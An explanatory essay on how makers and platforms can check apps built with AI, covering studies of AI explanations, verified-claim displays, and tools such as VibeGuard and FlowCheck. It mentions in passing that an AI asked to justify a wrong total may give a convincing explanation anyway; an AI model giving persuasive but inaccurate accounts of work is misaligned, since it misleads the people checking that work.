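The explanations were more misleading than they had to be because Irons and colleagues instructed the explaining AI to justify each answer but told participants it would check whether the answer was right. An AI instructed to find mistakes might have helped. People who saw the paragraphs rejected more correct answers, perhaps when a paragraph didn't contain everything they needed. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people who had the full text judged more accurately than those who had the AI explanation.

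A maker can apply this check by looking at the original record. For example, a treasurer who doubts the site's total should compare it with the payment service's list of transactions. If he asks the AI why the total is right, it may give a convincing explanation even if the total is wrong.

A display can also show how much checking has been done. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such a display with 81 people. Each person read three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text had no label, one had a banner saying that AI had made it, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims someone had verified, such as "5/5".

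| Display | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of false texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Count of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

This effect is far larger than that of any warning in Bo's experiment. But the researchers set the count by hand, always making it high for true texts and zero for false ones, so people who believed the count were always right. The topics may also explain some of the difference, because every false text that appeared with a count was about matcha, and every true text without a label was about quantum computing.

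Zhang and colleagues then built a program to calculate such a score and tested it on 200 AI answers. The program scored a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Web searches often turned up support for popular misconceptions. The part of the score that measured how much the AI contradicted itself did slightly better alone, at 60%.

People therefore responded strongly to a display that the researchers can't yet produce reliably. If an app-building platform showed "30 of 30 checks passed" beside the treasurer's preview, he would probably trust his site more. He couldn't judge from the total whether that trust was justified, because it doesn't show what the 30 checks were. The display would be safer if it listed each check and what hadn't been tested, for example "We have not tested whether members can see each other's emergency contacts."

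### Leaving the work to makers or building it into platforms

People start about 1.2 million projects a week on Lovable alone. Checking each one for an hour would take 30,000 people working full time, whereas a platform has to build a protection only once.

In a March speech, Richard Horne, who runs the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called for the rapid development of safeguards for AI coding tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. Computer Weekly reports that the centre wants AI models to learn secure design and suggests using AI to review code written by people and machines.

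Some safeguards require no action from the maker. A platform can make new applications private by default, keep test data separate from real data, and have the database refuse any request that no rule allows. It can also block publication when it finds a known kind of mistake. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a program that does this for files that should stay private, such as those containing passwords and keys. The work was prompted by an accident in March 2026, when Anthropic published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. The leak came from packaging settings that failed to exclude a file, not from an error in the code.

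In a test on eight small projects, VibeGuard blocked the seven with planted mistakes and let the clean one through. Two of the 19 problems it reported were false alarms. Xie planted the mistakes and also wrote VibeGuard, and expects it to miss more in real projects. It also wouldn't have caught the club's exposed contacts, because it doesn't test who can read a database. Xie argues that "security enforcement that depends on human review is not enforcement at all", which is still a good argument for automatic blocking where nobody reads the code.

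Defaults can't supply the club's own rules, though, such as one that lets coaches see medical notes but not unpaid fees. Vir and colleagues built FlowCheck to get such rules from the maker without asking her to read code. She clicks on a button in her application and then on whatever it should change. If she clicks on "Apply discount" and then on the total, the system checks whether every path through the code behind that button updates the total. It doesn't run the application to do this, and it gives the same verdict every time.

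Vir and colleagues introduced 30 faults into four applications. FlowCheck caught all of them with no false alarms, while the best of three AI reviewers caught 26. The comparison favoured FlowCheck because it had the exact rules that the faults broke, while the reviewers had at most a list of features and things to look out for. With more detailed instructions, the reviewers sometimes treated a fault as intentional. The 23 failures that arose naturally are a fairer guide to what FlowCheck can do, and its rules could fully cover 11 of them. FlowCheck also can't tell whether a number is right, because it checks only where the number comes from. It could confirm that the club's fee depends on the joining date and still pass a site that charges $40 instead of $60.

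Makers can also switch off a safe default or trust a passed scan too much. It's probably best for the maker and the platform each to do what only they can do. The treasurer could give the platform his table of who may see what. The platform could then create accounts for the Parks and the Lunds, send the requests he doesn't know how to write, and block publication while either family could reach the other's data. He would still have to work out the October fee by hand.
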